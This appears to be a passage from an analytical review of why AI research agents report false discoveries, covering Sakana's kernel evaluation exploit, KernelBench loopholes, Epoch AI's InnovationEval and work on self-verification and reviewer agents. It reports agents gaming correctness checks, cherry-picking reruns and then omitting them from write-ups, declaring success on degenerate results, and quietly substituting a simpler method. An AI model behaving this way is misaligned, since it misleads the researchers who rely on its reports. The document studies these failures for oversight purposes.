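The system accepted a kernel if its output matched PyTorch's within a tolerance. The researchers also report that they checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial or exploitative code. But they used the KernelBench tasks unchanged, although the evaluation group METR had already removed some trivial or abnormal tasks for its own study.

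Some kernels passed because they used what Sakana calls a "memory exploit" to avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared this to marking one's own homework. The amended paper doesn't explain the mechanism, but such an exploit could work if the evaluation code calculates the right answer with PyTorch and leaves it in the GPU's memory. A kernel that does nothing could then receive the same piece of memory for its output, and the comparison would find the right answer there. If the extra checks on the top kernels used the same evaluation code, they would have had the same flaw.

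People outside Sakana found the fault. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, who tested the kernels. In the news article *Sakana walks back claims*, Kowatek reports that another user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up. Kowatek also quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code. Sakana had published its kernels with the paper, which probably helped people check them so quickly.

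A short calculation could have raised doubts earlier. If a kernel already reaches a share *u* of the processor's maximum speed, another kernel doing the same arithmetic can be at most 1/*u* times as fast. Lange and colleagues mention that FlashAttention-2, a prominent kernel, reaches 35% of the maximum, so it could be sped up by a factor of at most about 2.9. A 381-fold gain requires a baseline that runs at less than 0.3% of the processor's maximum speed. Such baselines exist. For example, a program that multiplies by a diagonal matrix without skipping the zeros wastes nearly all its work, and a kernel that skips them could legitimately be 50 times faster. A huge speed-up is therefore a reason to inspect the kernel's code, but it isn't enough to reject the result.

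### How a few false kernels reach the top

Sakana's public statement said the exploit occurred "in a number of cases", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The amended paper uses the phrase "a small percentage of cases". Even a small percentage can badly distort the results of a search for the fastest kernel, because a kernel that skips the work will usually run faster than every kernel that does it.

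Sakana's archive lists 17,481 kernels as correct, or about 70 per task. If 1% of these were false and spread at random, about half of the tasks would contain at least one (1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5), and the search would report it as the best. The real exploits probably clustered on particular tasks, so fewer tasks would have been affected.

A search that keeps the fastest kernels that pass a test will find holes in the test even if the models write kernels more or less blindly, so none of the models needed to intend this. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, nevertheless said that the system had "cheated", according to a Nikkei Asia story summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

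Ha also said that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10–100%, or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times. Sakana made its evaluation code more robust and described the exploit in the paper's limitations section. The abstract still reports the median of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on some operations, without mentioning the problem. The median may be roughly right, since a few extreme values hardly change it.

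### The same benchmark again

Sakana's own researchers found a second inflated result, reported in the company's next paper, before anyone outside had complained. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Its average speed-up over PyTorch was 3.13 times, well ahead of a model that another company had trained specially to write kernels. When the researchers removed every task with a loophole, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the kernels with false speed-ups had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster than PyTorch.

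The fault here was in KernelBench's tasks. Its test compared outputs, but on some tasks a wrong kernel could produce an output close enough to pass. For example, if the right answers are all around 0.000001 and the test allows errors of 0.00001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. On other tasks, the output hardly changed with the random input, so a kernel could skip part of the calculation and still pass. KernelBench also tested each kernel on inputs of only one size.

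The researchers built a replacement benchmark that varies the inputs and their sizes. On its tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of those gains shrank on input sizes that the system hadn't optimised for, so a claim about speed can be too broad even when the kernel is correct and the timing is accurate.

The researchers also had language models screen kernels before the hardware test. On sets in which half of the kernels were faulty, the screeners were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on wrong numerical results. But each screener was tested on only 30 kernels, and the faults were ordinary mistakes rather than exploits, so the results are little evidence of whether such a screener would have caught the original problem.

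*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used the original archive as a comparison because no other public archive of its size had suitable results. For each of 59 problems, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked correct. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. They used Sakana's reported timings without rerunning the kernels, so their review could not correct timing errors.

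### Success declared over broken results

Sometimes a person stops a false discovery before anyone announces it. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to get language models to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the experiments. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the code. These models are now more than a year old.

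One agent in the system reviewed each experiment's output for statistical validity and for whether it had tested the intended hypothesis. Agents still reported success when the results were plainly degenerate, meaning too broken to carry information, as they would be if a detector gave every input the same score. Trehan and Chopra attribute this to the reviewing agent's reliance on report files from the execution stage instead of the raw logs. The reports led with whatever looked positive, and the reviewer repeated it.

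In one case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though their baseline scored 95% below established benchmarks. This is the same mistake as the comparison with the barely trained LSTM, but here there is no sign that the agents noticed. In another project, the coding agent was supposed to combine a learned simulator with a tree search. Training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps, and the agent rewrote the script to use a simpler, standard method, which it presented as more efficient. Any result would then have been about that method instead of the proposed one.

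Three of the four projects failed, and a person decided to stop most of the failed experiments. The fourth tested whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) can be detected by how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Its output was degenerate at one point, and no agent flagged this until a person intervened. The finished paper reported that the detector doesn't work well, passed a code audit, and was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions.

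People and Claude Code edited that paper together in two rounds, the second to tone down optimistic claims. In drafts, Claude Code tended to call work the "first ever paper" in its field. The published version reports a careful negative result and leaves out the false successes that preceded it.

Trehan and Chopra suspect that training models to be agreeable makes them interpret results too favourably, but they didn't test this. They tried only four ideas, ran no controlled comparisons and noted failures by observation, so the study can't show how common these failures are.

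### InnovationEval

In the clearest recent case, Epoch AI's InnovationEval study, agents knowingly produced a misleading result by choosing among their runs. The study tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Post-training is the stage that improves a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

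*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each tried to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Neither came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. Counting only the part within the task's scope, and comparing methods after similar training times, it achieved 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods available to Sol. Fable's method didn't improve performance.

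Both agents reported better results than these. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look better by chance. The effect is larger if an agent picks the best run separately for each dataset instead of picking one good run overall.

Suppose a new method changes nothing, and an agent trains it ten times and tests it on four datasets. On each dataset, scores vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54. Averaging over four datasets halves the noise, so

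best single run: 1.54 / √4 = 0.77 points of apparent gain

best run for each dataset: 1.54 points of apparent gain.

The second figure is twice as large, and quite possibly no single run achieved it. Agents can also save several checkpoints, or snapshots of the model, during each run. Five per run would give 50 candidates and an expected maximum of 2.25. The actual gain would be smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, but it would still grow with each extra checkpoint.

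To show that the new method worked, the agents needed to give the old method the same number of reruns and the same choice of checkpoints. In this example, the new method's advantage would then disappear. Someone who only wants a good model may reasonably keep the better of two runs, because models trained with the same method can actually differ in quality.

The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, so neither overlooked the problem the way an agent overlooks a bug. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. They don't claim to know how much was intentional cheating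 and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour.

The write-ups were misleading in other ways too. They described the new mechanisms in detail although the mechanisms did very little, and they barely mentioned earlier work that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". A program that traces reported numbers to result files would probably have found no fault with the scores, since they were real measurements.

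Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Neither model matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text.

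### Measuring code, selection and interpretation

The cases differ in where the fault lay, so they also differ in what a checker would have needed to see to catch it. The last column is an inference, because nobody tried these checks in advance.

| Case | Where the fault lay | Who found it | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI CUDA Engineer | Measuring code | Outside users | A separately written test of the same kernels |
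| Sakana's average of 3.13 | Tasks that wrong programs could pass | Its own researchers | New inputs with larger and more varied outputs |
| InnovationEval | Selection of runs | Epoch AI's researchers | A list of all runs, or equal reruns of the old method |
| Trehan and Chopra's projects | Interpretation | The people running them | Raw outputs, and the usual score of the baseline |

Repeating the measurement would have helped only with InnovationEval, where the gain came from luck. Reading the agents' reasoning might also have been most useful for InnovationEval, because the agents had written down what was wrong. The AI CUDA Engineer's reasoning may not have contained such an admission.

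The categories overlap somewhat. The flaw in Sakana's evaluation code let invalid kernels through, and the search for the fastest kernel then made them the headline results. An interpretation can also be wrong when the output is sound, as in the tabular study from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where the engineering worked but the conclusion went far beyond the results.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

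It is tempting to count such cases and conclude that agents' discoveries are often false, or that only a few have ever gone wrong. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = announcements × share that are false × share of the false ones that someone exposes publicly.

Five known cases could come from 50 announcements, if 10% were false and all the false ones were identified. They could also come from 1,000 announcements, if half were false and 1% of the false ones were identified. It is impossible to tell from the cases alone which situation is real.

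Outsiders are more likely to expose some false discoveries than others. Sakana claimed very large speedups on common operations and published the kernels, so people had a reason to check the claim and the means to do it. If the company had claimed a 20% gain and kept the code private, the same flaw might never have become public. Publicly known cases will therefore tend to be large errors in work that outsiders can rerun, and a collection of them will probably overrepresent faults in measurement code and underrepresent subtle misreadings of results.

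A list of public failures also omits errors corrected before publication. If Trehan and Chopra had published only their successful paper, outsiders wouldn't know that its output had been degenerate or that its drafts had contained exaggerated claims. Each such correction is evidence that an agent made a mistake, but also that a check worked. Because the list leaves out nearly all the checks that worked, it can't be used to estimate how reliable checking is.

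InnovationEval partly avoids this problem because Epoch AI examined the submissions whether or not they looked suspicious. But the main test had only two agents and one target technique. Both agents overstated their results, and even if they were a random sample of agents, the 95% interval for the true rate of overstatement would run from about 16% to 100%. Estimating a rate requires counting all the claims, including the sound ones. Shi and colleagues did this for the speedrun, so they could report what share of the claimed improvements was real.

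## Whether checking learned on mathematics and code carries over to experiments

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. The models learn much of their self-checking from that training. If this habit carries over to experiments, agents should catch more of their experimental errors as they get better at mathematics. Otherwise, a model could prove a hard theorem and still miss that its own script dropped 200 answers.

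### Rewarding right answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check computes the training signal, for example by comparing a final answer with the key or running a program's tests. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this method to a model that had only learned to predict text. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning in the required place. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to each answer's advantage:

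advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct format, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training didn't explicitly reward the model for checking its work, but its answers grew longer and began to include verification and alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation and started again from the beginning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain comes from the whole training process, and the researchers didn't measure how much of it was due to backtracking.

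### Rewarding a better second answer

An older method, SCoRe, rewards revision directly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. At the time, models often made their answers worse by revising them, as Huang and colleagues had shown. The now-obsolete Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on a set of competition problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% after it revised its answers.

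The researchers first trained the model to imitate successful corrections. It either learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the ones it made later, or learned to leave its answers almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts also failed, because a model can earn the full reward by answering well the first time and then repeating that answer.

SCoRe has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of

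α × (second reward − first reward).

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reimplemented SCoRe for comparison and set α to 10. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, which gives the following totals.

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 + 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |

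These totals seem to encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose. That evidently didn't happen in the original experiment, where accuracy on the first answer rose to 60.0%. Revision then raised accuracy to 64.4%, correcting wrong answers on 5.8% of the problems and making correct answers wrong on 1.4%. On HumanEval, revision raised another Gemini model's score from 52.4% to 64.6%, even though it was trained on a different set of programming problems.

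### Training a verifier beside a prover

Bad reasoning can lead to a right answer, and many proofs have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors) or 1 (complete), and the model earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs.

A verifier could still get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing a flaw that didn't exist. The researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate.

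The researchers then trained a prover to write a proof and grade it. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the prover's own score and *m* the quality of the prover's self-analysis. If the format is correct, the reward is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*.

A prover scores 0 if it calls a fatally flawed proof perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. A correct proof with an accurate self-analysis scores 1, so the prover gains something by admitting a flaw and much more by fixing it.

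DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To get these results, the model started with 64 proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. When it couldn't solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, which is what a research agent needs to do with a doubtful result.

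### The argument for transfer

These methods suggest an argument for expecting better checks of experiments:

1. Training on problems with verifiable answers rewards models for checking their work.
2. Checking is a general skill, so a model that learns it on mathematics and code can use it elsewhere.
3. Catching errors in experiments requires that skill.
4. Therefore, models that reason better will also check experiments better.

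The argument is plausible, and parts of it have support. But each premise is weaker than it looks.

### Whether the training rewards checking

Training on final answers rewards checking only when it leads to more right answers. It rewards a better first attempt just as much.

Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from examples that contain a lot of reflection. They took worked solutions in which a reasoning model had reached the right answer many times over and cut them off after the first, second, or up to the sixth time. They then trained two small models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the longest solutions gave an accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models had read many examples of checking and mostly became better at solving.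 (They learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning could have a different effect.)

When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward single answers instead of pairs, accuracy on the first answer rose to 61.8%, but revision lowered it to 59.4%. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Before they added a reward for accurate self-analysis, their prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

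This evidence suggests that a model learns to do some checking when it is rewarded for right answers, but learns to judge its own work much better when the reward depends on that judgement. This fits the earlier finding that more reasoning did not reliably remove self-attribution bias.

### Whether checking is one skill

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes closest to directly testing whether checking carries over between subjects. The researchers further trained copies of one small Qwen model in different fields, then had each copy judge its own solutions with the full reasoning visible. The table compares some of these copies on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

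| Further training | Maths: answers right (%) | Maths: self-judging score | Science: answers right (%) | Science: self-judging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 91.8 | 42.7 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 93.8 | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Science | 64.7 | 86.2 | 53.8 | 78.5 |
| Tool use | 57.6 | 95.3 | 46.1 | 81.1 |
| Five fields mixed | 81.2 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 42.6 |

Mathematics training helped the model answer science questions but made it much worse at judging its answers to them. After that training, it scored 56.2 on judging its science answers. If that score is plain accuracy, a model that approved every answer would have scored slightly higher, about 58.5. On mathematics, the same model did far better than it would have by approving every answer.

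Tool-use training had the opposite effect. It barely improved the answers but produced the best self-judging scores in both subjects. The researchers suggest that using tools requires a model to keep evaluating what they return. That is encouraging for research agents, which spend much of their time running tools and reading the output. But the study used only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and answering a science question is very different from running an experiment.

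Seeing the reasoning could also mislead the judge. On tasks with strict formatting rules, the reasoning might include a plan to write exactly three bullet points, and the judge would approve an answer with a different number. A research agent that rereads its plan instead of its run record could make the same mistake.

In scientific programming, the best solver wasn't the best tester either. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had 15 models write programs for 17 problems in engineering mechanics, such as the bending of a plate. The models also wrote tests, which counted as successful only if they accepted a correct program and rejected faulty ones. The best solver wrote correct programs 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests were successful, compared with 82.6% for the best tester. The models wrote these tests without running any code,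 so the difference might shrink for agents that can run it.

Other results are more favourable to transfer. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that after training on a single mathematics problem, a model used phrases such as "recheck" when answering questions from many subjects. The habit evidently spreads, though using such phrases doesn't show that the checks worked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models revise probabilities correctly as evidence arrives. Modern reasoning models gave exactly the right probabilities when the problem determined them, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. Revising probabilities is part of interpreting an experiment, but Gogleva and colleagues' agents mostly failed at an earlier step, working out what each hypothesis predicted.

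*VeriCUA* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a checker can learn to gather evidence and use that skill in new settings. It trained small models to judge whether an agent had completed a task on a computer, and let the judge request further checks of the live system before deciding. The judge's agreement with the correct verdicts was 74.1% without these checks and 82.0% with up to two rounds of them. It also beat every untrained judge it was compared with on mobile and web tasks that weren't in its training. But the live system contains the answer to whether a file exists or a setting has changed, so these are easier to check than whether a comparison is fair.

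Reflection seems to help less with open-ended work. Weatherhead and colleagues found that it raised the share of valid test items by 11 points when models had to invent them, compared with about 31 points when models could find and adapt existing trick questions.

### What makes experiments different

An experiment often has no known answer to check against. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5, which could run and revise its code, had a 96.5% chance of getting at least one of three attempts right and a 77.1% chance of getting all three right. Without a reference program, an agent can't simply pick out a correct attempt.

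Training on real experiments would also take a lot of computing time. DeepSeek's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. A program can compare that many answers with a key in little computing time. If each answer were an experiment that took one hour on one processor, the training would take about 600 processor-years. Guo and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with software engineering. They did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long, and the model improved little on those tasks.

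Another model can grade the work instead, but then the training signal is only as good as that model's judgement. Guo and colleagues avoided such graders for mathematics and code because models learn to exploit them. The risk is greater if a model grades itself. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model learns to approve nearly everything it writes, so its reward rises even though its work may get worse.

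*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with an automatic check brought limited gains on open-ended questions, whatever questions the researchers trained on. Larger gains required a reward model, which is trained to score answers. By contrast, training on ordinary chat questions with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with an automatic check. The study measured the quality of short answers, not how well models check their work, but it gives a reason not to assume that gains on checkable tasks spread evenly to other tasks.

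The measurement can also be faulty, which makes the reward wrong. Suppose a developer rewards agents for the accuracy of their new prompting method, and 16 agents run the experiment from the earlier example. Twelve count every question and report 59.2%, while four drop the unfinished answers and report 74.0%. By the formula above, the four faulty runs each get an advantage of +1.73 and the twelve sound ones each get −0.58. These are the same values as for right and wrong answers in the mathematics example, so training would teach the agents to drop unfinished answers.

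Agents can build such faults into the checks they write. *VerifierBench* (2026) had models write programs that decide whether another agent has completed a task. In selected cases, these programs imposed requirements that weren't part of the task. The models' own tests missed this because they included only solutions that met the extra requirements, or didn't check that any valid solution would pass. Hamdi and colleagues analyzed 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted after checking them. The tests shared an error with the program in 28.5% of cases and had inadequate coverage in 73.1%.

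### Stronger agents and the errors they leave

If better reasoning brought better checking, stronger agents might catch a larger share of their own errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They replayed each run up to its first complete solution and graded that solution with the official tests, so that they could compare the agent's own check with the test result.

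The ten agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time. On average, they detected 61.4% of the wrong solutions and accepted 90.3% of the right ones. The table shows five of the agents.

| Agent | First solution right (%) | Wrong solutions detected (%) | Detected errors repaired (%) | Final solution right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 46.4 |
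| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 75.5 | 78.7 |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors, but they did better because they made fewer errors and fixed more of the ones they found. Between two generations of same-size Qwen models, detection fell slightly, from 66.0% to 63.4%, while successful repairs rose from 32.7% to 55.0%.

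Strong agents avoid the easy errors, so the ones they make are probably harder to spot, and this result doesn't mean that they were worse at checking. A fair comparison would give every agent the same wrong solutions, which this study didn't do. Someone relying on an agent's solution, though, cares about the errors that remain after checking. When GPT-5.5's check found nothing wrong, the first solution was wrong 36% of the time.

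Training can improve this behaviour. Luo and colleagues had a small model write solutions and a stronger model check and repair them, then trained the small model on the checks and repairs. This raised the scores of three Qwen models by 9.7 to 16.9 points on the same kind of programming task. Much of the benefit didn't carry over to a different kind, where the scores changed by −2.2, +2.2 and +4.3 points.

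Ríos-García and colleagues offer some evidence from scientific tasks, though the models they tested are old. The stronger models proposed more hypotheses and collected more evidence, but their reasoning had much the same structure as the weaker models'. The researchers also gave some agents steps from an earlier successful run to start from. One or two steps were enough to help on a procedural task, but on tasks such as identifying a molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

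No published study appears to have measured how well the same models catch errors in both their mathematics and their own experiments. Researchers could do this by planting comparable errors in proofs, programs and experiments, and including sound work of each kind to measure false alarms. The evidence that checking skill transfers would be much stronger if, across several generations of models, the share of errors caught in experiments rose with the share caught in mathematics, without more false alarms.

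### What a proof checker can and can't confirm

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on a model's judgement. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, together with a version in Lean. Lean checks the proof by fixed rules, so the model that wrote it doesn't need to be good at checking.

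In one of Luo and colleagues' tasks, for example, an agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in Coq, another proof checker. Its first attempt misused an assumption. Coq rejected the proof at line 13 and printed the two expressions that didn't match, as it would have done however confident the agent was. The agent corrected that step, and Coq accepted the proof.

But a proof checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file, not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement in Lean that is false for ordinary subtraction. A reader also has to look for extra assumptions and for placeholders that make the checker skip a step. The Coq file in the agent's task started with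 two such placeholders. A checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting or whether an accompanying paper describes it correctly.

In mathematics, people can often deal with these gaps by reading the statement and its definitions, which may be much shorter than the proof. In an experiment, most of the difficulty lies in the equivalent gap. Lean could confirm that 592/800 is 74%, and even that a script correctly computes the average of the answers it keeps. It couldn't confirm that those answers are the right ones to count, that the comparison with the baseline is fair, or that the test questions measure the intended ability. These depend on facts about the world and on the experiment's purpose.

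Some parts of an experiment allow strict checks, such as whether a reported number matches a log file. The other parts have no comparable check, so progress in formally verified mathematics is weak evidence that agents' experimental conclusions are becoming more reliable.

### Why newer models might report more honestly

Newer agents write more trustworthy papers in at least one test, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where GPT-6 Astra had the best integrity scores. These scores can't establish that Astra checks its work better.

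Suppose an older agent makes ten errors in a paper and catches six, leaving four. A newer agent could leave only one by checking better and catching nine of ten, or by making 2.5 errors on average and catching the same 60%. The finished papers would look equally good. The second explanation is plausible because, in Luo and colleagues' results, stronger agents made fewer errors but didn't detect a larger share of them.

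Other explanations are possible. A newer model may copy numbers more carefully, plan experiments it can finish, or have been trained specifically not to make false claims. The agents also ran in different software. Several of these factors could contribute at once, and which matters most is an open question.

An agent that makes fewer errors will produce better work on familiar kinds of experiment, but it may be no better at noticing when something unfamiliar goes wrong. To test whether newer models make fewer errors or catch more of them, researchers could give old and new models the same finished experiments, some sound and some with planted faults, and ask each model to write the report. All the models would start with the same errors, so differences in the errors that remained would come from checking and reporting. Asking each model to list the faults it found before writing the report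 would help separate those two.

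## Reviewer agents built on the same model

A reviewer agent, which is a model instance assigned to criticise or approve another agent's work, may still catch errors that the other agent leaves in. The reviewer often runs on the same model as the author. Developers mostly use four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | What it may share with the author |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | The work and the conversation that produced it | The conversation and the model's weaknesses |
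| Same model in a fresh context | The work, sometimes with the original request | The model's weaknesses |
| Different model | The work, sometimes with the original request | Weaknesses common to many models |
| Reviewer with access to the run | Code, logs and data, often with the means to rerun them | Any fault that it copies from the code |

Developers can combine access to the run with any of the other three. A fresh context reduces self-attribution bias, but the reviewer can still miss an error for the same reason the author did.

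### How much a second reviewer adds

Let *m* be the share of errors that each of two reviewers misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The correlation compares how often both miss an error with how often they would by chance:

ρ = (share missed by both − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

Rearranging gives

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

The table shows the result when each reviewer misses 40% of the errors.

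| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − *m*)(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer catches the remaining errors at half its overall hit rate.

A second reviewer can catch more errors, but it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound results, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If the agent acts on a flag from either reviewer, the pair misses 16% of errors and wrongly flags 19% of sound results. If the agent acts only when both reviewers flag a result, false alarms fall to 1% of sound results, but the pair misses 64% of errors.

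Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even when the reviewers have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. Using the same model for both reviews probably raises the correlation.

### Fresh sessions and different models

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these arrangements over 900 review sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 documents in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Reviewers couldn't run anything. They listed the errors they found, and a program matched their lists to the planted ones.

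Song scored each review by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported errors that match planted ones) and recall (the share of planted errors found). The table omits the versions in which a different model also saw the original request.

| Reviewer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude, fresh context | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
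| Claude, same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Claude, same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

All the reviewers missed most of the errors. The 1.5-point difference between Claude's reviews in a fresh context and in the original session could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26). Song's earlier report, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found a clear advantage for fresh contexts, but it tested only the first of three runs, which happened to be the best one for fresh contexts. Claude did significantly worse when asked to look again in the same session than when it reviewed the work in a fresh context.

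The overlap between reviews also suggests that changing the context didn't change which errors Claude found. Two fresh Claude reviews of the same document shared 52% of the planted errors that either had found, while a fresh review and a same-session review shared 60%. A Claude review and a review by a different model shared only 37–46%.

One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh Claude reviews. The gain was 14 points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 22 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share found only to 58.0%.

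Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 were found by both, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Together they found 85 errors, while independent reviewers with the same hit rates would have found about 96.

The gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. The GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors and the second Claude review found at most 37, so the Claude review had less to add even if its misses had been independent of the first review's. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 documents where every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, which wasn't a significant difference.

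This is a preprint by a single author, and it has several other weaknesses:

- The matching program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its matches by hand.
- It counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms, so the true precision could be higher.
- It relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, which may have lowered their scores.
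- Claude had also planted the errors, according to Song's logs, and it is unclear whether this made them easier or harder for Claude to find.
- The records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

### A different reviewer or a better one

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* shows more directly how much the reviewer's ability matters. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competitive programming problems. In a separate call, a reviewer read the problem and the draft, then wrote the final version without running the code.

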